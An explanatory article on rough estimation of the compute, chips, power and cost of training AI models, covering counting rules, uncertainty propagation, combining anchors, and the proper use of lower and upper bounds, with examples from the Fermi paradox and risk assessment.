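# Rough estimates and lower bounds in forecasting what AI systems need

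## What is estimated, and how a rough estimate is made

People who forecast what AI systems will need usually estimate one of five quantities: the computation needed to train a model, the computation needed to run it, the chips, the electricity the chips use, and the total cost. These quantities are linked, so a forecast of one tends to lead to forecasts of the others. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and extended the trends. They calculated that if growth continues at the same pace, the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million AI chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and require 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

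Companies seldom publish the figures that would make much of this guesswork unnecessary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on what they disclose. Only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computation the final training run of their main model took. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on every indicator about computation, and AI21 Labs, which had given a figure the year before, no longer did. Outside researchers believe the developers that disclosed least trained the models that took the most computation. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found in December 2026 that half the models that belonged on her chart of training computation were missing because nobody had enough information for even a crude guess.

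Companies usually withhold training compute figures for competitive reasons. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of disclosure when he released a partial figure that same month, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In other cases nobody has built the system yet, so there is no figure to disclose. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question about whether anyone would train a model with a billion billion billion operations before June 2027. The largest training run known at the time used about half that many.

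A back-of-the-envelope estimate is a short calculation from a few rough inputs, meant to be right to within about a factor of ten (an order of magnitude). The physicist Enrico Fermi made the method famous. At the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico in July 1945, he dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed, measured how far it carried them, and estimated the yield at 10 kilotons of TNT. The accepted value today is about 21 kilotons. In the classic classroom exercise in his style, students estimate how many piano tuners work in Chicago. Hardly anyone knows the number, but most people can make a fair guess at the city's population, the share of households with a piano, how often a piano needs tuning, and how many pianos a tuner can tune in a day. Multiplying and dividing these guesses often gives a tolerable answer, partly because guesses that are too high offset others that are too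 low.

### Units and counting rules

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The training run is the computation that produces the model from data. The computer feeds text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction a little better. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request.

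Both consist of enormous numbers of additions and multiplications. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A FLOP figure is an amount of computation, like kilometres travelled, while the speed of a chip or computer is given in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Since the amounts run to dozens of digits, estimators write 1e27 for a one followed by 27 zeros. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, gives totals for OpenAI's series of models: 1.8e19 FLOP to train GPT-1 in 2018, 2.1e25 for GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly 1e27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The last is more than fifty million times the first.

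Two rules give most of the estimates in this field:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

The 2 comes from the forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, as the appendix on computation in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, explains that the backward pass involves two calculations for each layer, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs. Each takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass. Training therefore takes 2 operations per parameter per token for the forward pass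 and 4 for the backward pass, which makes 6.

The estimator counts only "active" parameters because, in a design called mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. The rest add no arithmetic for that token.

*UberWeb* (2026) has an entry for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. For this model, the training rule gives 6 × 8e9 × 3.6e13, or about 1.7e24 FLOP. For inference, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 1e11 × 1e3, or 2e14 FLOP, to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. Five trillion such answers would use as much computation as a training run of 1e27 FLOP.

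The rules are approximate. The GPT-3 paper's calculation leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another, because it typically makes up less than 10% of the total for the models in question. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 8 for the constant, depending on the model's design. The short rule can be checked against Epoch AI's worked example of the original transformer, the 2017 model on which today's language models build. Counting the operations layer by layer gives 7.0e18 FLOP. The short rule, with 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6e18, which is more than a third too high. Most of the excess comes from the tables that turn words into numbers and back, because the rule counts their parameters even though turning words into numbers takes almost no arithmetic. An error of this size doesn't matter in an estimate that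 only aims at the right order of magnitude.

A bigger complication is that models now generate a lot of text during training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates answers and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, another for a reference copy of the model to evaluate it, and the standard 6 FLOP per parameter to learn from it. If the reference copy is the same size as the model, the total is about 10 FLOP per parameter per token. Applying the factor of 6 to all of training therefore underestimates the compute this stage uses.

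There is also a way to reach the total without knowing anything about the model's design:

training FLOP ≈ number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. Chips fall well short of that speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because some work does not divide evenly among thousands of processors. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50% for large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database. The guide uses the example of ImageGPT, an image model for which OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s. Assuming 30% utilisation gives an estimate of 8.1e21 FLOP for the run. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation.

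The inputs for both methods have become scarce. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Where both methods fail, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's computation by comparing its test scores with those of models whose computation it knows.

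It also labels each estimate by its uncertainty. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. It labels its figure for GPT-4 speculative because the figure rests on secondhand reports of how long the training lasted and on what hardware. The two significant digits in 2.1e25 can suggest that people outside OpenAI know the value more precisely than they do.

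### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to finish a training run of 1e27 FLOP in 100 days. How many chips does it need?

The size is realistic, being close to Bhatia's figure for GPT-6 Astra. A model with 2 trillion active parameters and about 83 trillion training tokens would get there by the rule of 6, though many other combinations would too. For the speed of a chip, Pilz and colleagues supply a convenient anchor, meaning a known or separately estimated quantity from which an estimate can start. Colossus, a machine belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and a combined peak speed of 2e20 FLOP/s, so each chip contributed 1e15. Take 40% for utilisation, the middle of the usual range. A hundred days is 8.64e6 seconds. Then:

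1e27 / (1e15 × 0.4 × 8.64e6) ≈ 290,000 chips

In practice, then, each chip performs 4e14 operations per second, or about 3.5e21 over the 100 days, so reaching 1e27 takes some 290,000 chips. Colossus as it stood in March 2025 would have needed about 145 days to do the same job. Utilisation is the least certain input. At 30% the estimate rises to about 386,000 chips, and at 50% it falls to about 231,000, so the result varies by a factor of 1.7 depending on this guess alone.

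The number of chips also determines roughly how much power is needed. Epoch AI's guide starts with the 700 watts that an H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated large training runs in the middle of the decade, draws at full load. It multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other needs of the building, which gives almost 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 400 megawatts for 290,000 chips. Scaling up from Colossus, which required about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, gives 435 megawatts. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Colossus figure comes from Pilz and colleagues, who drew on Epoch AI's hardware data for their power estimates. Running at either level for 100 days would take roughly one terawatt-hour.

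The cost can be estimated the same way. Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. At that rate, the larger machine would cost about $10 billion. This is the price of the equipment, which can do other work after the 100 days, so only part of it should be counted as the cost of one run.

### Estimates, bounds and needs

The figure of 290,000 chips is a central estimate, which its author thinks is about as likely to be too high as too low. A lower bound is a number that the author thinks the true value exceeds, and an upper bound is a number that the author thinks the true value does not exceed. The author may be certain of a bound or state a probability that it holds.

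McCandlish's partial disclosure is an example of an upper bound. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. The limit includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the internet forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, because McCandlish said only "most."

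The calculation above shows how many chips are enough for a run of 1e27 FLOP in 100 days, given the assumptions, but not whether a model with some particular ability needs a run of that size. Suppose the company completes the run and the model can do the work of a competent accountant. The company has then shown that 1e27 FLOP is enough to produce such a model, but the minimum could be the same amount, a tenth of it, or a thousandth. One working example therefore puts an upper bound on the requirement but no lower bound. Establishing a lower bound is much harder, because it requires a reason why every method that uses less compute would fail.

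Developers sometimes find ways to get similar results with fewer resources. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several tests, which Stanford HAI credits to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Some of its results are weaker. On one mathematics test that Stanford HAI charts, OLMo 3 scored 78.1%, while every other model shown scored above 91%. Still, Grok 4's size does not show that a model needs that many parameters to match its performance on the tests where the two are close.

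Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training took about 5e26 FLOP, at least five times what most of the 2026 Claude models took. McCandlish says that some of the models trained with less than 1e26 FLOP advanced the state of the art, and he attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. 凤凰网 reports that he also concluded that a law covering only models above 1e26 FLOP can miss highly capable ones. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 1e25 FLOP for large developers.

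## Theory: combining rough factors and separate anchors

A back-of-the-envelope estimate multiplies its inputs, so errors in the inputs multiply as well. One input that is three times too high and another that is three times too low cancel out, while two that are both three times too high make the answer nine times too high. Logarithms make this easier to follow, because they turn multiplication into addition:

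log(a × b × c) = log a + log b + log c

In base-10 logarithms, overestimating or underestimating by a factor of 3 is an error of 0.48, and by a factor of 10 an error of 1. Here, an input "uncertain by a factor of 3" has a standard deviation of 0.48 on this scale, so the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between a third of the guess and three times the guess.

If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. For n inputs with standard deviations s1 to sn on the log scale:

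standard deviation of the product = √(s1² + s2² + … + sn²)

If five inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, the uncertainty in the base-10 logarithm of their product is √5 × 0.48 ≈ 1.07, so the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12 (10^1.07). The factor rises to about 70 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, and to about 240 (3^5) if the errors are perfectly correlated. Such correlations are easy to introduce by accident. For example, someone who overrates a company's ambitions may guess too many chips, too long a training run and too high a utilisation.

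The same arithmetic works for 90% ranges. If five independent inputs each qualify as "confident" on Epoch AI's scale (within a factor of 3), their product is accurate to within a factor of 12, slightly too wide to qualify as "likely" (within a factor of 10).

Because the formula squares the uncertainties, the largest one dominates. If three inputs are uncertain by a factor of 2 and a fourth by a factor of 10, the product is uncertain by a factor of 13. Finding the exact values of the first three would only bring this down to 10, while narrowing the fourth from 10 to 3 would bring it down to 5.

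### Mean and median

A "best guess" can be the median, which is as likely to be too high as too low, or the mean, which is the average over all the possibilities. For very uncertain quantities, the two are far apart. If the true value is equally likely to be a tenth of the guess or ten times the guess, the mean is about 5 times the guess, because the high value is much further above the guess than the low value is below it.

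The usual model for this kind of uncertainty is the lognormal distribution, a bell curve on the log scale. For a lognormal quantity:

mean = median × exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation in natural logarithms

An uncertainty of one order of magnitude makes s equal to 2.3, so the mean is about 14 times the median. Suppose a forecaster's median estimate of the training compute that some ability requires is 1e27 FLOP, uncertain by a factor of 10. If the run must finish in 100 days on the chips from the earlier worked example, the median number of chips it needs is 290,000 and the mean is 4.1 million.

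The median is the natural central estimate. The mean suits someone budgeting for many such projects, who cares about the total. But in this case the mean is too high seven times out of eight, and about 62% of it comes from the 2% of possibilities in which the true need is more than 100 times the median. The forecaster usually knows least about these extreme cases. If the forecaster can rule them out, the mean falls from 14 times the median to about 5.5 times.

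### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

Some questions need the whole distribution. If a company can afford 1e26 FLOP, the median requirement is 1e27, and the uncertainty is one order of magnitude, there is about one chance in six that 1e26 is enough, which a comparison of the two numbers alone would miss.

The standard example of how much this can matter comes from astronomy. In 1950 Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of a civilisation around each should have produced many civilisations, yet nobody has detected one. The usual tool for this question is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. People almost always use a single number for each factor.

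Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this habit creates the paradox. Their toy example has nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. With every factor set to its midpoint of 0.1, the chance of a civilisation around any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it has none is 3.7e-44. When Sandberg and his co-authors instead drew each factor at random from its range, many times over, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

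The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, since the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. The spread around it differs. The median is only about 9, and a few low draws together make an empty galaxy likely.

For the real equation, the three authors first drew each factor at random from other researchers' published values. This gave a 30% probability of fewer than one civilisation, which they treat as the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy, even though 64% of the published estimates of the number of civilisations exceed 100. When they instead used ranges based on their own reading of the science, the mean was 27 million civilisations, the median was 0.32, and the probability of fewer than one was 52%.

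The lesson about method is more secure than the conclusion about aliens. Most of the low tail comes from the rate at which life begins on a suitable planet, to which Sandberg and colleagues give a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the uncertainty in this rate gives a 41% probability of fewer than one civilisation. The share of planets with life cannot exceed one but can be arbitrarily close to zero, so widening the range mostly adds cases in which the galaxy is empty. A reader with reasons to think life starts easily need not accept the 52%. The calculation also treats the factors as independent, although Sandberg and colleagues checked two possible causes of correlation, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found modest effects.

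A more recent model shows how much individual values can change the answer. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) estimated the probability that a signal from another civilisation would have reached Earth in the roughly 65 years that people have been able to detect one. With values based partly on Earth's history and partly on guesses, their upper bound on this probability was 27% for civilisations within 500 light-years. Cutting two of the extinction rates from 0.1 to 0.01 raised it to 100%. Also cutting the time for which a civilisation remains detectable, from 1,000 years to 100, lowered it to 43%. They then drew the uncertain values at random from wide ranges, which gave a median below 42%, or below 6% if habitable planets typically develop as slowly as Earth did. Spahn and Teufl call their ranges arbitrary, so this method still relies on judgement, but it states the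 uncertainty about each input explicitly, so others can dispute it.

### Combining whole estimates

A forecaster often has several estimates of the same quantity, each from a different anchor. The ordinary average works badly when they differ by orders of magnitude. The average of 1e24 and 1e28 is about 5e27, or half the larger number, so the smaller one has almost no effect. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, gives 1e26. It suits quantities for which being ten times too high and ten times too low are errors of the same size.

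More precise anchors should get more weight. If the errors are independent, the best weight for each anchor is inversely proportional to its variance on the log scale. Suppose anchor A is 1e26 with an uncertainty of a factor of 10, and anchor B is 1e28 with an uncertainty of a factor of 100. Their variances are 1 and 4, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 2.5e26. Equal weights would have given 1e27.

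Correlated errors change the weights, sometimes drastically. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the general solution to work by Bates and Granger in 1969. For two anchors whose errors have correlation r, it comes to:

weight of A = (sB² − r sA sB) / (sA² + sB² − 2 r sA sB)

With r = 0.5, the weights in the example become 1 and 0, so anchor B adds nothing. With a higher correlation, B's weight is negative.

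Nobody can reliably measure r from a handful of anchors for a one-time event. Even forecasters with long records to learn from struggle to beat equal weights, partly because estimating the weights introduces errors. Wang and colleagues note that an equal-weight average came third for yearly data in M4, a large competition between forecasting methods. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default for anchors of similar quality, with less weight for one that is clearly rougher.

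### Averaging or multiplying distributions

If each anchor comes with a distribution, the forecaster must also decide how to combine the distributions. Averaging them is right when the anchors are rival hypotheses and only one can be true. A developer may have trained a model from scratch or built it on an older one, for example, and the two possibilities imply very different amounts of computation. The rule then follows from elementary probability:

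P(x) = P(A is right) × P(x if A is right) + P(B is right) × P(x if B is right)

Minka (2002) makes the same point about averaging statistical models weighted by their probabilities. He calls this "soft model selection", which assumes that exactly one of the models produced the data.

Multiplying the distributions is right when each anchor is separate evidence about the same quantity. For example, counting a training run's operations and multiplying the number of chips by their running time are two ways to measure the same number, and a value is plausible only if it fits both. The forecaster then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

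Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain the difference between shared and separate information with a panel of climate experts who all give an event a probability of 0.9. If the experts have the same information, the panel's probability should stay at 0.9. If each started with a much lower probability and then learned something different that pointed to the event, the panel's probability should be above 0.9, because together they have more evidence than any one of them. For three experts who started at 0.5, multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.999. Any background information they share should be counted only once.

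Dietrich and List favour a geometric average of the probabilities when people interpret the same evidence differently. This shifts the centre without adding precision. They think ordinary averaging can be defended as fair, but not as a way of using evidence. Their objection applies to weights that reflect the competence of the people giving opinions, not to the formula above, where the weights are probabilities that rival hypotheses are true.

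The choice matters most when anchors are far apart. Take one at 1e26 and another at 1e30, each uncertain by a factor of 10 and with equal weight. All three methods put the median at 1e28:

| Method | Uncertainty of the result (one standard deviation) | Probability of a value within a factor of 3 of 1e28 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the distributions | factor of 170 | 6% |
| Take their geometric average | factor of 10 | 37% |
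| Multiply them | factor of 5 | 50% |

Averaging leaves two humps with little between them. Multiplying gives a single narrow hump at a value that either anchor, taken alone, makes unlikely.

### How many anchors are there really?

Multiplication and plain averaging both reward a forecaster for having more anchors, but five anchors that share an error are not worth five. Let each anchor's logarithm be the true value plus an error with standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between any two of the errors. The variance of the average of N anchors combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

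[N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = s² × [1 + (N − 1) r] / N

For independent anchors the variance would be s² divided by their number. The correlated anchors are therefore worth as much as this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

Five anchors with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. If each anchor is uncertain by a factor of 10, the geometric mean of five independent anchors is uncertain by a factor of 2.8. With r = 0.5 the factor is 6, and adding more anchors can't bring it below 5.

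The formula goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) credit him in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, where they calculate that thirty answers from one language model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging reduces the error that differs from one estimate to the next but leaves shared error unchanged. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that the upper bounds on the precision of dependent sources tend to be "remarkably low".

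Since r is hard to measure, a forecaster can test independence in practice by listing each anchor's inputs, replacing any that are themselves estimates with the inputs behind them, and crossing out those that appear in more than one list. The two power estimates for the 290,000-chip machine both use the same chip count and Epoch AI's hardware data. Once those are crossed out, the second estimate has few inputs left, so the pair counts as roughly one anchor. A meter reading from Colossus would have been an independent second anchor for the power each chip needs.

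The list also gives a rough value for r, the share of an anchor's variance that comes from the recurring inputs. Suppose five anchors all use one input that is uncertain by a factor of 10, and each multiplies it by something of its own that is uncertain by a factor of 3. The shared variance is 1 out of a total of 1.23, so r is 0.81 and the five anchors count as about 1.2 independent ones. Taking the geometric mean of the five separate parts first, then multiplying by the shared input once, makes it clearer why the result is still uncertain by a factor of more than 10: most of the uncertainty comes from the shared input. Several anchors in a well-known forecast of the computation needed to train human-level AI share a figure for the brain in this way.

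If only some anchors overlap, the forecaster can group them. Suppose three out of five are the same estimate in different forms. A plain average counts that estimate three times and is worth only 2.3 independent anchors, while an average that counts it once is worth 3. The test can still miss some overlap, because an estimator who already knows someone else's answer may keep revising until the two agree, and this won't show up in a list of inputs.

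### When anchors disagree

Independent anchors should differ by about as much as their stated uncertainties imply. For the anchors at 1e26 and 1e30, the difference should have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude. The gap is 4 orders of magnitude, and if both uncertainties were right, a gap at least that large would occur only about once in 200 times. The forecaster should check whether the anchors are estimates of the same quantity before averaging them.

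Two people could agree on every fact about the 290,000-chip machine and still give very different costs for its 100-day run. One counts the full purchase price of $10 billion. The other assumes the equipment lasts four years and counts only 100 days' share of the price, about $700 million. The geometric mean, $2.6 billion, is neither the price of the equipment nor the run's share of it. Estimates of computation can also differ in what they count. One may cover only the final training run while another includes all the experiments before it, or one may count a multiplication and an addition as two operations and another as one.

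In a more extreme case, from the Drake equation, estimates of the number of habitable planets per planetary system run from less than 1e-12 to more than 1. According to Sandberg and colleagues, much of the disagreement is about which conditions belong under "habitable" and which belong in the next factor, the share of habitable planets on which life begins. When they count any rocky planet at a suitable distance from its star as habitable, they put the uncertainty at about two orders of magnitude instead of twelve.

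If two anchors still differ widely once they measure the same quantity, at least one of them is probably less certain than its author thought. The forecaster can look for the faulty input and widen the range of the anchor that uses it. If the anchors rest on incompatible assumptions, the forecaster should average their distributions and publish the combined distribution with both peaks, because neither assumption supports a single number between the peaks.

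## Theory: what makes an estimate a lower bound, and why to label it

The formulas for combining anchors assume that every anchor is a central estimate, but some figures are lower bounds. Readers can't always tell, because people use "lower bound" for four different kinds of number, one of which doesn't justify the words "at least".

A strict limit is a number that the true value cannot fall below. No chip runs faster than its peak speed, so utilisation cannot exceed 100%. A run of 1e27 FLOP in 100 days on chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s therefore takes at least about 116,000 chips.

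A low percentile is a number that the true value exceeds with a stated probability. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "speculative", which implies a low percentile for that estimate. If errors in both directions are equally likely, there is a 95% probability that the training took more than 7e23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the published estimate.

A partial count adds up some costs and leaves out others that are certainly above zero. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and other research. The cost of the final runs is a lower bound on the full cost of developing the models, which was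 about ten times as high. The widely quoted cost figure from the Chinese company DeepSeek is also a partial count.

People also say "lower bound" when they mean a central estimate with one or two cautious inputs. In the earlier worked example, assuming 50% utilisation instead of 40% lowered the estimate from 290,000 chips to 231,000. But if the size of the run, 1e27 FLOP, is uncertain by a factor of 3, there is a 42% chance that the company needs fewer than 231,000 chips, even if utilisation is only 40%. Caution about one input doesn't protect against an error in another, so this estimate doesn't justify saying that the company needs "at least" 231,000 chips.

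### Rules of direction

Bounds on positive quantities combine as follows:

lower bound on a + lower bound on b → lower bound on a + b

lower bound on a × lower bound on b → lower bound on a × b

lower bound on a ÷ upper bound on b → lower bound on a ÷ b

For a quotient to be a lower bound, its denominator must be an upper bound, because dividing by a larger number gives a smaller result. Any number subtracted must also be an upper bound, for the same reason.

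Suppose a training run takes at least 5e26 FLOP, lasts at most 150 days (1.296e7 seconds) and achieves at most 50% utilisation. Then:

5e26 / (1e15 × 0.5 × 1.296e7) ≈ 77,000 chips

The company needs at least 77,000 chips if each input is a limit. The 50% is only the top of the usual range, and an unusually efficient company might beat it. The chip's speed may not be a limit either, which is easier to overlook because the speed looks like a known fact. Denain and Wu put the peak of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at 9.89e14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1.513e15 with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. At the higher speed, 51,000 chips would be enough, so 77,000 would not be a lower bound.

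Setting every input low is a common mistake. Denain and Wu convert computation into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume that utilisation is probably between 15% and 35% for most of training, and that an hour on one chip probably costs between $1.50 and $3.00. For a run of 1e24 FLOP on H800s with 16-bit numbers, the medians of both ranges (23% and $2.12) give a cost of $2.6 million. The low ends of both ranges give a higher cost, $2.8 million, because the run takes more chip-hours at low utilisation. A lower bound combines the low price with the high utilisation, which gives $1.2 million.

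### From a requirement to a date

A lower bound on what a system needs gives the earliest date at which someone could build it. Suppose the system needs at least 1e28 FLOP, the largest affordable run today is 1e27, and this amount grows fourfold each year. Then:

years to wait = log(need / affordable today) / log(annual growth)

The lower bound implies a wait of 1.7 years. A forecaster whose central estimate of the need is 1e29 should expect to wait 3.3 years, so reporting 1.7 years as a forecast would understate the wait by about half. Even as a minimum, 1.7 years is right only if growth cannot exceed fourfold a year. With sixfold growth, the minimum falls to 1.3 years.

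An upper bound on the computation an AI system needs gives the latest date by which someone could afford it, though other obstacles could still delay the system. A dispute over one well-known forecast was largely about whether it was such a bound. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a model comparable to the human brain. Her report, known as "biological anchors", gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, which is roughly AI that can automate much of scientific and technological progress. She argued that once this route is affordable, someone will take it or find a cheaper one, so the estimated date would tend to be too late. But her model also left out obstacles such as a shortage of suitable data, and on balance she considered the result a "rough central estimate".

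In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky defends the report's median as a soft upper bound against the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had denied that it was any kind of bound. Yudkowsky thought a scaled-up version of existing models would probably stop improving well short of human intelligence, in which case we could not infer the cost of a method that works from the cost of training one. The objection is serious because Cotra's upper bound rested on a hypothetical system rather than a working one.

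The word "bound" also needs care when reading Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, yet he puts the probability of its arrival by then at 50%, which makes 2060 his median. He bounds the probability itself, finding it hard to see how anyone could defend a figure below 25% or above 75%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. This counts much more against reading the estimate as a central date than against reading it as a soft upper bound.

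### What goes wrong without a label

Suppose a forecaster collects three unlabelled figures for the training compute that some ability requires. The first, 1e24 FLOP, is a lower bound, and the other two, 1e26 and 1e27 FLOP, are central estimates. The geometric mean of all three is 4.6e25 FLOP. If the forecaster knew that the first figure was a bound, they would use it only to rule out lower values. Both central estimates are above it, so the forecaster would take their geometric mean, 3.2e26 FLOP, which is about seven times higher.

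The mistake is easier to see with a higher bound. Averaging a bound of 1e26 with the two central estimates would give 2.2e26, lower than the 3.2e26 they give alone. But learning that the true value exceeds 1e26 can't be a reason to lower the estimate. If the combined estimate of 3.2e26 is uncertain by a factor of 10, about 31% of the probability lies below 1e26. Removing that part and rescaling the rest raises the median to 7.9e26.

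Unlabelled bounds also distort comparisons, because some are much further from the truth than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, illustrate this with two chemicals. Chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but regulators overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A.

Similarly, the cost of final training runs is a poor guide to total spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies whose spending Denain and Wu analysed. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its R&D computing, while Z.ai spent at least $216 million. Z.ai's figure is a lower bound because it covers only outside computing services and leaves out hardware the company owns. Yet Denain and Wu's estimates imply that final runs cost MiniMax more over roughly a year, about $32 million compared with about $27 million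 for Z.ai. These estimates are rough enough that their order could be wrong, and even if it is right, they leave out most of each company's spending on R&D computing.

### How caution compounds

Suppose an estimate multiplies five independent, equally uncertain lognormal inputs, and the estimator sets each one at its 10th percentile, which is 1.28 standard deviations below its median on the log scale. On that scale, the product is 5 × 1.28 input standard deviations below its median, but its own standard deviation is only √5 times that of one input. The product is therefore √5 × 1.28, or about 2.87, of its own standard deviations below its median. The true value has about a 99.8% chance of being higher, though the estimator may think the chance is 90%.

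*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) also calls this effect "creeping safety". *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two ways to measure it, the percentile that the result actually reaches and the ratio between the result and the value at the intended percentile. If each of five inputs is uncertain by a factor of 3, multiplying their 10th percentiles gives a result about 1,100 times lower than the product's median. The product's true 10th percentile is only 23 times lower, so the result is too low by a factor of almost 50. To reach the true 10th percentile, the estimator would have to set each input at about its 28th percentile.

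Petroleum geologists have the same problem when they estimate reserves by multiplying the area of a field, the thickness of the productive rock and the amount of oil or gas they can recover per unit volume of that rock. The AAPG Wiki, a petroleum geology reference, warns that multiplying three inputs that each have a 90% chance of being too low gives a product with a 98.7% chance of being too low.

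Much of the debate about compounding concerns toxic chemicals, where caution means setting inputs high. The US Environmental Protection Agency aimed to clean up contaminated sites so that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed would face a cancer risk above its goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, argued that the agency's instructions combined cautious assumptions and so required far more cleanup than that target did. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that multiplying five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, gives 32 times the expected risk. They also cite an analysis of a dry-cleaning fluid in which two possible values for each of three factors produced risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

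In *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*, EPA staff accepted that caution compounds as critics described when all the inputs have the same spread and shape, but said this is rarely the case. Often one input is far more uncertain than the rest, and then how cautious the result is depends mostly on whether that input is set cautiously. Suppose four inputs are uncertain by a factor of 1.25 and a fifth by a factor of 10. Setting all five at their 10th percentiles puts the product at about the 4th percentile. Setting only the fifth at its 10th percentile puts the product at the 10th, and setting only the other four at theirs puts it at the 31st.

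Correlation between the inputs' errors weakens compounding too. In the example with five equally uncertain inputs, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair moves the product of the 10th percentiles from the 0.2th percentile of the overall product to the 5th. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is exactly the 10th percentile.

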